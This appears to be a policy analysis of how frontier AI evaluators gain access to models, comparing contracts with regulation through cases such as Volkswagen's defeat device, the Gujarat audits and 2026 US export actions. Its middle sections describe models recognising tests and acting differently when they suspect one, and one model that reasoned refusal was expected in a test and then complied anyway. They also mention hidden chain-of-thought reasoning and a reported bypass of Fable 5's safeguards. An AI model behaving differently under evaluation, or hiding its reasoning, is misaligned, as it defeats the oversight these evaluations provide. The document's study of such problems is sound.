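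- Independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees per audit for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Under the existing system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest auditors. Plants under the new rules also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants cut the most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

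This is strong evidence that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects what they report. The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking measurements.

Access terms were much the same in both groups of the experiment. Auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured a required list of pollutants, and reported in a standard format. These fixed terms did not prevent widespread false reporting while the plants chose and paid the auditors. Because the researchers did not vary the terms, the results cannot show whether longer visits or fuller records would have helped.

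The remedy would also be difficult to apply to frontier AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, all qualified to do roughly the same work, whereas few organisations can evaluate a frontier model and many of them specialise. Engineers can also repeat a pollution reading with standard equipment, but two competent AI evaluators may disagree in good faith.

Paying evaluators from a public fund would remove only part of their dependence on developers. METR already takes no money from AI companies, but it uses the free tokens and access they provide. A public fund could buy the tokens, but only the developer can supply an unreleased model, so METR would still depend on the developer's goodwill unless a law guaranteed access.

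### Volkswagen and the test it knew in advance

Plants in both Gujarat groups knew when the auditors were coming, so they could have run their pollution controls harder on the day. Volkswagen programmed its cars to do something similar by recognising the published procedure that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used to test emissions. According to the EPA notice quoted in Autocar's *VW emissions scandal*, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running, and the air pressure. When these matched the test, the car ran a "dyno calibration" that met the legal limits. Otherwise it switched to a "road calibration" with weaker emissions controls.

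Volkswagen's diesel cars passed in the laboratory but emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard on the road, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The agency accused the company in September 2015 over cars from model years 2009 to 2015. Regulators uncovered the software responsible after an independent analysis, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. A week after the accusation, the EPA wrote to manufacturers that it was adding tests to look for such software, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015).

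The weakness in this case was a predictable test, which is a separate matter from access terms, although critics of regulator-set terms could cite the case as a warning. A regulator can publish an evaluator's rights, such as 20 days with the final checkpoint, and still let the evaluator keep its tests secret. The EPA could make cheating harder without abandoning its emissions limits by testing for something the manufacturers could not fully prepare for.

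Negotiation can also reveal a test in advance. A developer that insists on agreeing the scope and methods, or that logs an evaluator's prompts, may learn enough to train the model to do well on the next round of tests without making it safer in general. The EU's Code of Practice addresses part of this problem by restricting what signatories may do with evaluators' data. An evaluator not covered by such a rule would have to negotiate the same protection in its contract.

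### Treating the minimum as the maximum

A developer might respond to a legal minimum by giving evaluators only the minimum. If the rule guarantees 20 business days, a company that would have allowed 30 may allow only 20, and cite the rule when an evaluator asks for more time.

In the bargaining model, a minimum raises any bargain that would have fallen below it and leaves the others unchanged. In practice, a minimum can also change what people regard as generous, so a developer that would have agreed to more may offer only the minimum. Suppose that one developer would have agreed to a depth of 0.2 and another to 0.5, and a regulator sets a minimum of 0.3. If the second developer keeps to its original terms, the average rises from 0.35 to 0.4. If it drops to the minimum, the average falls to 0.3, which is lower than it would have been without the rule.

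Evidence from Gujarat offers limited support for this worry. Auditors there reported false pollution readings, many of them just below the limit, presumably because much lower ones would have been more likely to attract the regulator's attention. This shows that a pass mark can become a target. But the comparison with access terms is loose, because the Gujarat case involved falsified reports and a ceiling on pollution.

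The risk that developers will cut access to the required minimum seems small at present for testing time. Most documented evaluations have lasted two weeks or less, so a 20-day minimum would lengthen far more of them than it could shorten. The risk is greater for terms where some evaluators already get more than a rule would require. For instance, developers could use a rule that guaranteed only black-box access as an excuse to withdraw the training records and checkpoints that some evaluators obtained in OpenAI's four November agreements.

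A developer can also meet a minimum while making the access less useful. It could grant all 20 days but set a low limit on queries, or answer technical questions so slowly that the evaluator loses a week. A regulator could add a limit for each of these, but the list would never be complete. Requiring the evaluator to report anything that materially impeded its work would cover obstructions that the rule's drafters didn't foresee.

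### Supplying an unrepresentative checkpoint

A developer could give the evaluator a checkpoint that seems safer or less capable than the model it plans to release. Checkpoints also differ for innocent reasons, because training continues and developers fix problems until shortly before launch. A discrepancy therefore doesn't prove gaming, and a dishonest developer could attribute it to these routine changes.

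METR has tried to reduce this risk with written assurances. For the October 2025 review, it asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that:

- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous capability.
- METR's access was enough to get performance comparable to the best Anthropic had seen internally.
- No feature unknown to METR would substantially change the model's relevant capabilities.

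After reading Anthropic's answers, which remain private, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them privately. METR had done only one interview by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistency with the answers.

The follow-up questions were more useful than the interview. Anthropic first said that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to hide its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its own report. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest, but an evaluator entitled only to a completed questionnaire would have been left with it.

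METR could not verify everything it was told. For example, it had no direct way to check Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into the newer model. A false answer might damage a company's reputation if discovered, and a regulator could add a legal penalty. A regulator could also require the developer to record a cryptographic fingerprint of the tested weights, a short code that changes if the weights change. Matching codes would show that the tested and released weights were identical. If the codes differed, the evaluator could repeat a sample of its tests on the released version, as the engineers in Gujarat did with a sample of readings. Filters and other safeguards outside the weights would need a separate check.

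### Models that recognise tests

A frontier model may be able to tell a test from real use, as Volkswagen's software could. The main legal difference is that Volkswagen's software was a prohibited device, while a model may acquire the ability as a side effect of becoming more capable. A rule against deliberate cheating would not necessarily cover an ability that nobody designed.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models. The researchers assembled 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model to identify the tests. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. In the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest. The researchers regard the scores as an upper bound on what models would notice unprompted, provided the models answered honestly.

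Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. *SayDo* (2026) examined how models handle dangerous instructions, including when they control simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, compared with 39% of the others. Two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they seemed to suspect a test. But the study found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes, and in one episode a model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" response to a simulated test, then carried out the instruction anyway. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of suspicion, since the more artificial scenarios may have been easier to refuse.

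*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of evaluation awareness was measured. A regulator that required evaluators to test for evaluation awareness would therefore have to define the term or accept results that were hard to compare.

Li and colleagues also show a problem with fixing the test itself. They chose the best combination for each model from 20 questions. An earlier study had used the same set of questions for every model, which underestimated some models' awareness by up to 0.08. The fixed set worked about as well as any for GPT-5.4 but worse for others, and Li and colleagues found no way to predict which models it would suit. A regulator that prescribed the questions could easily get an outdated or misleading score for the next model.

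Access terms can help evaluators write tests that models are less likely to recognise as tests. Li and colleagues had to use public collections of conversations, which probably don't match any developer's real traffic. The developer has the real conversations, so evaluators would benefit from a right to samples with personal information removed. They also need the model's raw reasoning. *SayDo* found no sign of evaluation awareness in Claude Fable 5.2, but it had only summaries of that model's reasoning, which could have omitted a passing suspicion that it was being tested.

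### Remedies under each approach

Most forms of gaming have a possible remedy under either approach, but the developer must agree to any remedy in a contract, and a regulator must be able to enforce any remedy in a rule.

| Form of gaming | Remedy in a contract | Remedy in a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring a lenient evaluator | Publish the access terms, so that readers can discount a shallow evaluation | Assign evaluators, or set minimum terms for all of them |
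| Withdrawing before bad findings appear | Name the participants at the start | Require a public notice of withdrawal |
| Using future access to influence the report | Agree several evaluations in advance | Guarantee access whatever earlier reports found |
| Preparing for a known test | Keep prompts private and bar the developer from logging them | Add unannounced tests |
| Stopping at the minimum | Let the evaluator publish requests that the developer refused | Review the minimum regularly |
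| Supplying an unrepresentative checkpoint | Written assurances, staff interviews and a retest after release | The same checks, with penalties for false answers |
| Releasing a model that recognises tests | Share raw reasoning and samples of real use | Require that access, but leave the choice of tests to the evaluator |

A developer that intends to game an evaluation can refuse contract terms that would expose it. Even a well-meaning developer may resist naming participants at the start or publishing the requests it refused, because both could embarrass it. METR let developers leave its pilot without public disclosure to make the pilot possible, and an evaluator with less standing would presumably find it harder to insist on better terms.

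A regulator can set access terms without the developer's consent, but those terms deter gaming only if someone checks. Suppose a regulator repeats one evaluation in five, the rate in Gujarat, and each repeat exposes a substituted checkpoint half the time. The developer then faces a 10% chance of discovery, so the fine would have to be more than ten times its gain from the substitution to make cheating unprofitable on average. Better detection would allow a smaller fine, but experiments on substituted answers have shown that detection can depend on deep access. If the regulator guaranteed only black-box access, its checks might be too weak.

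On balance, negotiated terms seem easier to game. The developer can weaken them before the evaluation starts, often without leaving a public record, and the evaluator has reasons to accept. Evading a fixed rule takes more effort and leaves evidence that can be checked against the rule, such as an access period that is a week short or a model checkpoint that doesn't match. Fixed rules have the largest advantage when they cover rights of access and publication. They lose that advantage if the regulator also fixes the test questions, because a developer can then prepare for them, as Volkswagen did for emissions tests.

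## Which approach gives developers and evaluators more legal certainty?

Nobody can hold a developer or an evaluator to its access terms unless both know what the terms require. A contract can state the requirements in detail for the parties that sign it. A published law usually has less detail but covers everyone in its scope. In 2026 the US government also controlled access to some frontier models through private letters and an unpublished framework, which gave the companies little of the certainty that a contract or a published law can provide.

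### What each side needs to know in advance

Developers need to know that their trade secrets will stay protected. The law generally protects a trade secret only while it remains secret and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it that way. A developer that showed its training methods to an evaluator with no duty of confidentiality could lose that protection permanently. A contract creates this duty, but a law that required developers to give evaluators access would have to impose it, as the EU does on the Commission's experts.

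Developers also want equal treatment, because a company bears the cost and risk alone if it opens its records and its competitors don't. And they want a compliance test they can apply before a release. A threshold based on training computation, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, comes close, since a developer can calculate the figure before training starts. But Tech Policy Press points out that developers can plan their training to stay just under such a threshold, and that cheap further training can change what a model can do. It recommends using the threshold only as a first screen, alongside tests of dangerous capabilities. A computation threshold may therefore be the easiest rule to follow but miss some of the models that most need testing.

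Evaluators need to know whether the developer can sue them. Permission separates authorised testing from computer misuse, so an evaluator that signs a contract and stays within its limits removes most of the risk of being sued for misuse, along with most copyright claims the developer itself could bring. But the contract also creates duties the evaluator could breach. Under the excerpts OpenAI released in 2025, the terms of the agreement are confidential, so an evaluator could breach the agreement just by describing its access.

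An evaluator also needs to know whether it may publish its findings and whether it will have access to the next model. A contract can set precise terms for publication, even if those terms let the developer decide. It can guarantee access only while it is in force.

### What a contract cannot settle

A contract can be more exact than any law now in force. It can specify the checkpoint, the token budget, the deadline for redactions and the procedure for disputes. However, it generally binds only the parties that sign it.

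A developer and an evaluator cannot waive other people's rights by agreement. In Irregular's hacking exercises for OpenAI, the model broke into a real website whose owner had not consented. OpenAI and Irregular could decide in advance which of them would pay for such damage, but they could not take away the owner's right to sue. Similarly, a developer cannot waive other people's rights in records that contain customers' personal data or third parties' copyrighted work. The researchers' letter of September 2026 exempts third parties' data from the access it demands, which is legally safer but leaves evaluators with less to examine.

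Contracts may also fail to protect the developer's employees. The agreement governs what the evaluator may receive, but employees who talk to the evaluator still have to follow the developer's own policies. A developer could promise the evaluator not to punish staff for conversations within the agreed scope. In some legal systems, staff could enforce that promise without having signed the contract, if the parties made it for their benefit. Without such a promise, or a law to the same effect, employees have to judge the risk of punishment themselves.

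### The dismissal of three OpenAI employees

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about the reasons. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during the Hugging Face investigation.

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, gives the employees' account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she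 had once needed the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

Korbak added that talking to METR "was my job", in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*. He believes OpenAI really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor AI agents' reasoning.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had all broken clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. According to its statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its investigation found a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the employees' public letter. The company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also said it was finalising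 contracts with outside assessors, and it announced four of them in November.

The public evidence does not show which account is right. OpenAI has not described the alleged breach in enough detail for outsiders to assess it, and METR declined to comment. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who is sympathetic to the researchers, accepts that a company can have legal and ethical reasons for keeping such details private.

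Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, its remaining staff cannot tell from the public record what is allowed when they talk to evaluators. Their former colleague's job was to talk to one, and he says he lost that job over how he did it, but neither side has published an example of what OpenAI found unacceptable. The three asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups, so that "no one has to guess". OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

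The list of approved employees in OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research provides some legal certainty. It is clearer than the situation Korbak described, but it achieves this by closing most of the private channels. The FRONTIER Act would give auditors a legal right of access to staff, but that right would not by itself protect the jobs of the people they interview.

### Safe harbours for evaluators

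The proposals for a safe harbour from liability differ in whom they cover and, more importantly, in whose lawsuits they would stop.

| Proposal | Who would get protection | Against what | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments to NTIA | Researchers studying AI risks | Liability for their research | Requests recorded in a 2024 report |
| Brundage and colleagues | Auditors who follow established good practice | Liability for their work | Research proposal of 2026 |
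| AI Evaluator Forum's letter | Embedded evaluators | Retaliation by the developer, including lawsuits | Voluntary condition |
| EU Code of Practice | Evaluators of released models who follow its rules | Legal or technical retaliation by developers that sign | In use, but voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed evaluators | Nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for wilful misconduct | Bill in committee |

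The FRONTIER Act's protection concerns catastrophic harm, so it would mostly help an evaluator that had approved a model which later caused a disaster. It would do little for a researcher if a developer sued them for scraping data or breaking its terms of service. The Code of Practice addresses the risk of such lawsuits, but only for developers that have signed it and only once a model is on the market.

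Brundage and colleagues' condition is sensible, since a safe harbour with no conditions could protect people who steal data and call it research. But the condition depends on agreement about what counts as good practice. Where evaluators still disagree about methods, a researcher might learn only in court whether a test qualified. A published list of protected activities would give more certainty, though it might omit new kinds of test.

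A safe harbour would also give evaluators more bargaining power. An evaluator that can lawfully study the public product without signing anything has less reason to accept a harsh confidentiality clause.

### The US and UK testing agreements

Government evaluators have mostly relied on agreements too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include all frontier developers. In May 2026, NIST's testing centre, CAISI, announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to the blog post *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026).

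Henry de Zoete, director of the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote to a parliamentary committee chair that the institute has "long-standing arrangements" to test models from major developers. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes the letter.

A developer that signs such an agreement knows who will test its model, but may not know what the government will do with the results. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if it can lead to enforcement. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the same reluctance in Europe, where developers hesitate to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. A clear limit on how officials may use test results could therefore matter to a developer as much as the access terms.

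### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that told agencies to design a voluntary framework for government testing. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were covered, using a classified process to measure their hacking abilities.

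The order leaves some terms uncertain for both developers and the government's testers. Thirty days is a maximum, so the testers have no guaranteed period. The order calls for "appropriate" protection of confidential information and intellectual property but doesn't say what that means. It also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer whose secrets leaked would have to find another law to sue under.

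The order seemed clear on mandatory licensing and preclearance, since its section on frontier models authorised neither. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully impose either without statutory authority, and that the courts would quickly stop an attempt. But ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used another method to stop a release.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

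Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent it a letter ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

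The government acted after Amazon researchers reportedly got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform hacking tasks. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. But one official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of "begging them" to cooperate.

The reasons for the order are still not entirely clear. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos?*, mentions a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with it. If a company does not know which behaviour led to an order, it cannot be sure how to avoid another.

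The letter relied on two legal grounds, which Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* describes:

- A 2018 law allows the department to put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Existing regulations let it tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

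Both powers existed before the dispute, and the government has controlled software exports for decades. Treating access to a model as an export was new. Hoefer explains that export rules suit a file that one party sends to another, but fit awkwardly when users only send questions to a model and its weights never move. Harvard Law Review also calls the regulations a "strained fit". The department could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items instead, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

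The order of 12 June would therefore have been hard to predict from the rules published by 11 June. Anthropic's earlier cooperation did not help it either. Before the launch, the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic also had a testing agreement with CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, the department that issued the order.

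Evaluators could lose access in the same way. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the order covered cyber defenders in partner countries and foreign staff of American companies. The order presumably interrupted the UK institute's work on Fable 5's safeguards, which had continued after the release. No clause in a contract with Anthropic could have prevented this, because Anthropic had to obey the order.

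On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and at the end of the month it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. The department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

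Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic some idea of what the government expected. The Atlantic Council objects that the two sides negotiated the terms in private, which gave other developers no clear guidance. The phrase "if circumstances change" leaves even Anthropic unsure what would bring the controls back.

The Atlantic Council wants Congress to require a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before the government can suspend public access to a model. The finding would go to congressional committees within 48 hours, and an emergency order would expire after 30 days without new evidence. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a law sets out a fair and transparent process. Either change would still allow a sudden shutdown, but the developer would know what the government had to prove.

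### The unpublished testing framework

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on 26 June, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, it released the model only to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after the action against Anthropic, a request of this kind was voluntary in name only. The think tank, a frequent critic of the administration, concedes that the action itself may have been legitimate. It mainly objects that no public rule limits how officials use this power, so they could favour one company over its competitor without anyone outside knowing.

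The administration finished its voluntary framework by early August but told companies it would not publish the text. Officials briefed a handful of invited firms, Semafor reported, and some in the industry worried that other firms might not take part because they knew too little about the framework. Showing the rules to only some competitors also makes it hard to treat them all equally.

Neither the government nor the companies have to publish test results or disclose which companies took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". A developer with good government contacts may therefore get workable guidance in private. That helps the developer plan its release, but an outside evaluator still can't tell whether its own access will be affected.

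Conner's (2026) Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, listed basic questions that were still unanswered in October, including which models the framework covers, who has access to its text, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Most lawyers could not read the text. The Information reported that, in early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

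The government could keep the test questions classified and still publish the conditions that trigger a review, the notice a developer will get and the way to appeal. The Atlantic Council recommends this division because companies cannot plan around a standard they cannot see. There is a reasonable case for keeping the questions themselves secret, partly because details of hacking tests could help attackers.

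### The block on early access for the UK institute

Whether developers could share models with foreign governments had become a practical question in September. Anthropic did not give the UK institute early access to Mythos 5.1, and de Zoete wrote that no organisation outside the United States had received it. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their next models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, from the institute until American authorities had tested them.

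A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Yet de Zoete said the institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Both statements could be true if American testers had finished with Astra first. Without a published policy, the institute could not plan on a fixed place in the testing order or a fixed date for its tests.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would again test leading models before release. Narayan said he was very confident that the institute would get the latest generation of models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, but added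 that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

That caution seems justified, because lobbying had restored the access and the institute got no published right that would stop a later administration from asking developers to withhold models again. A British law requiring early access would not fully solve this, since an American developer could then face conflicting demands from the two governments. To have certainty, a foreign evaluator would need an agreement between the governments as well as terms with the developer.

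### Certainty from contracts and from published rules

The table compares the certainty available from a contract, a published rule and the US framework.

| | Signed contract | Published general rule | Unpublished US framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the terms | The parties, unless they publish them | Anyone | Officials and the firms they have briefed |
| Who is covered | The parties | Everyone who meets the stated conditions | Unclear to outsiders |
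| Level of detail | As exact as the parties choose | Often general, with a few fixed numbers | Unknown |
| How the terms change | By agreement, or when the contract ends | Usually through a public procedure | The government can revise them privately |
| Who can enforce them | Either party | A regulator, and sometimes the people affected | The order gives nobody a right to enforce it against the government |

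A well-drafted contract gives the most certainty for a single engagement. If it sets dates, names the model checkpoint and limits redactions, the evaluator can plan its work without asking a regulator what the law means. A published rule is more dependable over several model generations, and it shows evaluators with no negotiating experience what others are entitled to.

Certainty should not be confused with good terms. A law that plainly barred evaluators from publishing anything would be both certain and harmful.

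Hoefer draws attention to how a government makes its rules. In public rule-making, officials publish a draft, and affected companies and evaluators can comment before it takes effect. When officials decide case by case, each decision becomes a precedent, and the precedents can add up to an unwritten rule. Case-by-case decisions may be unavoidable at first with a new technology. But precedents guide other companies only if they can read the decisions, and the letters to Anthropic were private.

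Private pressure also weakens a developer's position against the government. RUSI argues that without a common standard, each company has to negotiate alone, and that a company in Anthropic's position had little leverage. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries. Such a company could cite a common standard when officials ask for more than the standard requires.

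### What does "appropriate" access add?

The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access and explains the word, but not precisely enough to settle, for example, whether an evaluator looking for hidden objectives needs a model's activations. RUSI's complaint that the Code doesn't define "appropriate" is therefore only partly right.

Even so, the word means that a signatory to the Code needs a reason to refuse access to activations. It must be able to defend the refusal to the AI Office by reference to the risk and the test, whereas a developer bound only by a contract can refuse without giving a reason. Concern that competitors might learn something would not fully justify a refusal if the evaluator could do the work in a secure room. The standard also rules out extreme cases, such as offering only a public chat window for a test that depends on the model's internals.

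The benefit comes too late for many evaluators. An evaluator with a week of access cannot wait for the AI Office to decide whether a week was appropriate, and the Code provides no quick way to get a ruling. Developers worry that a regulator will decide after the release that they should have offered more access. Some might therefore provide more than the test needs, which could weaken security somewhat, and others might offer little and expect to persuade the regulator that it was enough.

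A vague standard can become more precise as a regulator applies it and publishes its reasons. The AI Office is well placed to do this because it sees evaluators' terms in the Model Reports. It could publish anonymised examples of terms it found adequate or inadequate for particular kinds of test. Developers and evaluators could then cite these examples, and the Office would not have to fix one schedule for every model. The US order also uses the word "appropriate" about protecting developers' secrets, but while the framework is unpublished, companies outside the briefings cannot learn how officials interpret the word.

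## What happened in industries that have tried both approaches?

In the EU, outsiders' access to energy networks and to data held by large online platforms once depended largely on the private owners' consent. The same was true of local telephone networks in the United States. In each case, a law then limited the owners' freedom to refuse access or dictate its terms.

### Germany's negotiated access to power lines

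An electricity supplier that owns no power lines has to use another company's, and in the 1990s the owner of the lines usually sold electricity too. The EU's first electricity directive, adopted in 1996, required member states to open these networks in stages. France insisted on keeping a largely integrated industry, and the compromise let each state choose how outside suppliers would get access. According to the European Parliament's summary, states could choose "negotiated third party access", in which the supplier and the network owner agree on terms, or a "single buyer" system, in which one company handles purchasing centrally. The directive also allowed regulated access at published tariffs.

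Germany was the only European country to choose negotiation, according to the study *Negotiated Third Party Access*. Associations of utilities and industrial energy users wrote framework agreements on how to calculate network charges, so suppliers did not have to start each negotiation from nothing. The associations signed the first electricity agreement in 1998 and replaced it in 1999 and again in 2001. The 1998 version added a charge for carrying power more than 100 kilometres, which discouraged trade across the country, and the 1999 version dropped it. Negotiated terms could therefore improve quickly, as OpenAI's terms for METR did in 2026.

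Germany's negotiated agreements on access to electricity networks did not bring in much competition. *Negotiated third party access to electricity supply networks in Germany* (Horstmann, 2003) found that new entrants still supplied little electricity six years after the directive. Matthias Kurth, Germany's first energy regulator, told Holtaway in *Regulating Germany* that the associations' agreements were a compromise "weak from the outset", because the companies had little interest in the stated objectives. Kurth had some reason to be harsh about the system his agency replaced, but Horstmann had reached a similar conclusion about its results before the agency took over.

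*Negotiated Third Party Access* is more favorable, concluding that negotiated access can be economically effective under certain conditions and that Germany's requirement to publish network charges made the market more transparent. The German experience also doesn't show the effect of negotiation alone, because Germany had no energy regulator in those years and a supplier that disliked an offer had to turn to the competition authorities or the courts. The same negotiations might have gone better with a quick arbitrator.

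### Why the EU stopped offering the choice

*Directive 2003/54/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2003) required regulated access to electricity networks throughout the EU. Owners had to apply published tariffs to all eligible customers without discrimination, and a regulator had to approve the tariffs, or the method of calculating them, in advance. A parallel directive did the same for gas pipelines. Talus, in *Evolution of the Sector-Specific Regulatory Framework*, bases the case for guaranteed access on natural monopoly. Building a second grid would usually cost too much, so a supplier that the owner turns away has no other way to reach customers.

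Regulated access did not remove the owner's reasons to obstruct. *EU Energy Law*, by Johnston and Block, quotes the European Commission as writing in 2007 that legally and functionally separating a company's network and supply businesses did "not solve the fundamental conflict of interest". The supply business still wanted to maximise its sales, while the network business had to serve rival suppliers fairly. A further set of directives in 2009 therefore required stronger separation, with a full split of ownership as one option.

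The German gas market shows how long it can take to work out access terms in practice. Germany created its energy regulator in 2005, but pipeline operators then wrote their own cooperation agreement. According to Holtaway's *Successful networking*, the regulator banned some of the resulting access contracts as anti-competitive and gave companies until 1 October 2007 to adapt the rest. Holtaway describes the gas market until then as "virtually non-existent".

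A right to use a pipeline is also of little use if another company has already booked all its capacity. EUbusiness reports that the energy company E.ON promised to reduce its bookings in one German gas grid to 50% of entry capacity from October 2015, and in another to 64%, to make room for competitors. An AI evaluator with a right to test a model could face the same problem if the developer had no computing capacity or staff time to spare.

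A law can also leave a regulator too little discretion. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice found that German ordinances did this for tariffs and conditions of access, according to CMS's *Update on AgNes proceedings*. The regulator was therefore not independent enough of the government that wrote the ordinances. This is a reason for an AI statute to grant the right of access and leave technical details to an independent authority.

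The gas directives of 2003 and 2009 still let states use negotiated access, regulated access or both for gas storage, although an owner that negotiated had to do so in good faith and publish its main commercial conditions. A gas supplier that dislikes one site's terms may be able to use another site, vary its imports or buy gas on the market, so a storage owner can face competition that a pipeline owner does not. An unreleased AI model is like a pipeline in this respect because only its developer can supply it, while a released open-weight model is closer to storage because an evaluator can run it without the developer's help.

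### Negotiation with an arbitrator in American telecommunications

A new telephone company cannot attract customers if they can't call people on the existing network. It therefore needs interconnection, which is a link between its network and the network of the established local company (the incumbent). It may also want to rent parts of the incumbent's network. Congress addressed both needs in 1996 by adding sections 251 and 252 to the Communications Act.

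Section 251 requires both the incumbent and the newcomer to negotiate the terms in good faith (GovInfo). Section 252 then sets a timetable, which Davis and Zearfoss (1996) summarised soon after the law passed. In the table, "the commission" means the state's utility regulator.

| When | Step |
|---|---|
| At any point in the talks | Either party may ask the commission to mediate |
| Day 135 to day 160 after the request | Either party may ask the commission to arbitrate the issues still open |
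| 25 days after the commission receives that petition | Last day for the other party to respond |
| Nine months after the original request | Deadline for the commission to decide the open issues |
| After the parties submit their agreement | The commission has 90 days to approve or reject a negotiated agreement, and 30 days for an arbitrated one |

The Federal Communications Commission's *47 CFR Part 51* lets a state commission approve a negotiated agreement that does not comply with its rules, so the rules work as a default rather than as minimum terms. A newcomer may accept less than the default in return for something it values more, or it can refuse and take the dispute to arbitration. In the bargaining model, the option of arbitration raises what the weaker party gets if the talks fail. The state commission can still reject a negotiated deal that discriminates against another carrier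 or harms the public interest, which gives some protection to people outside the contract.

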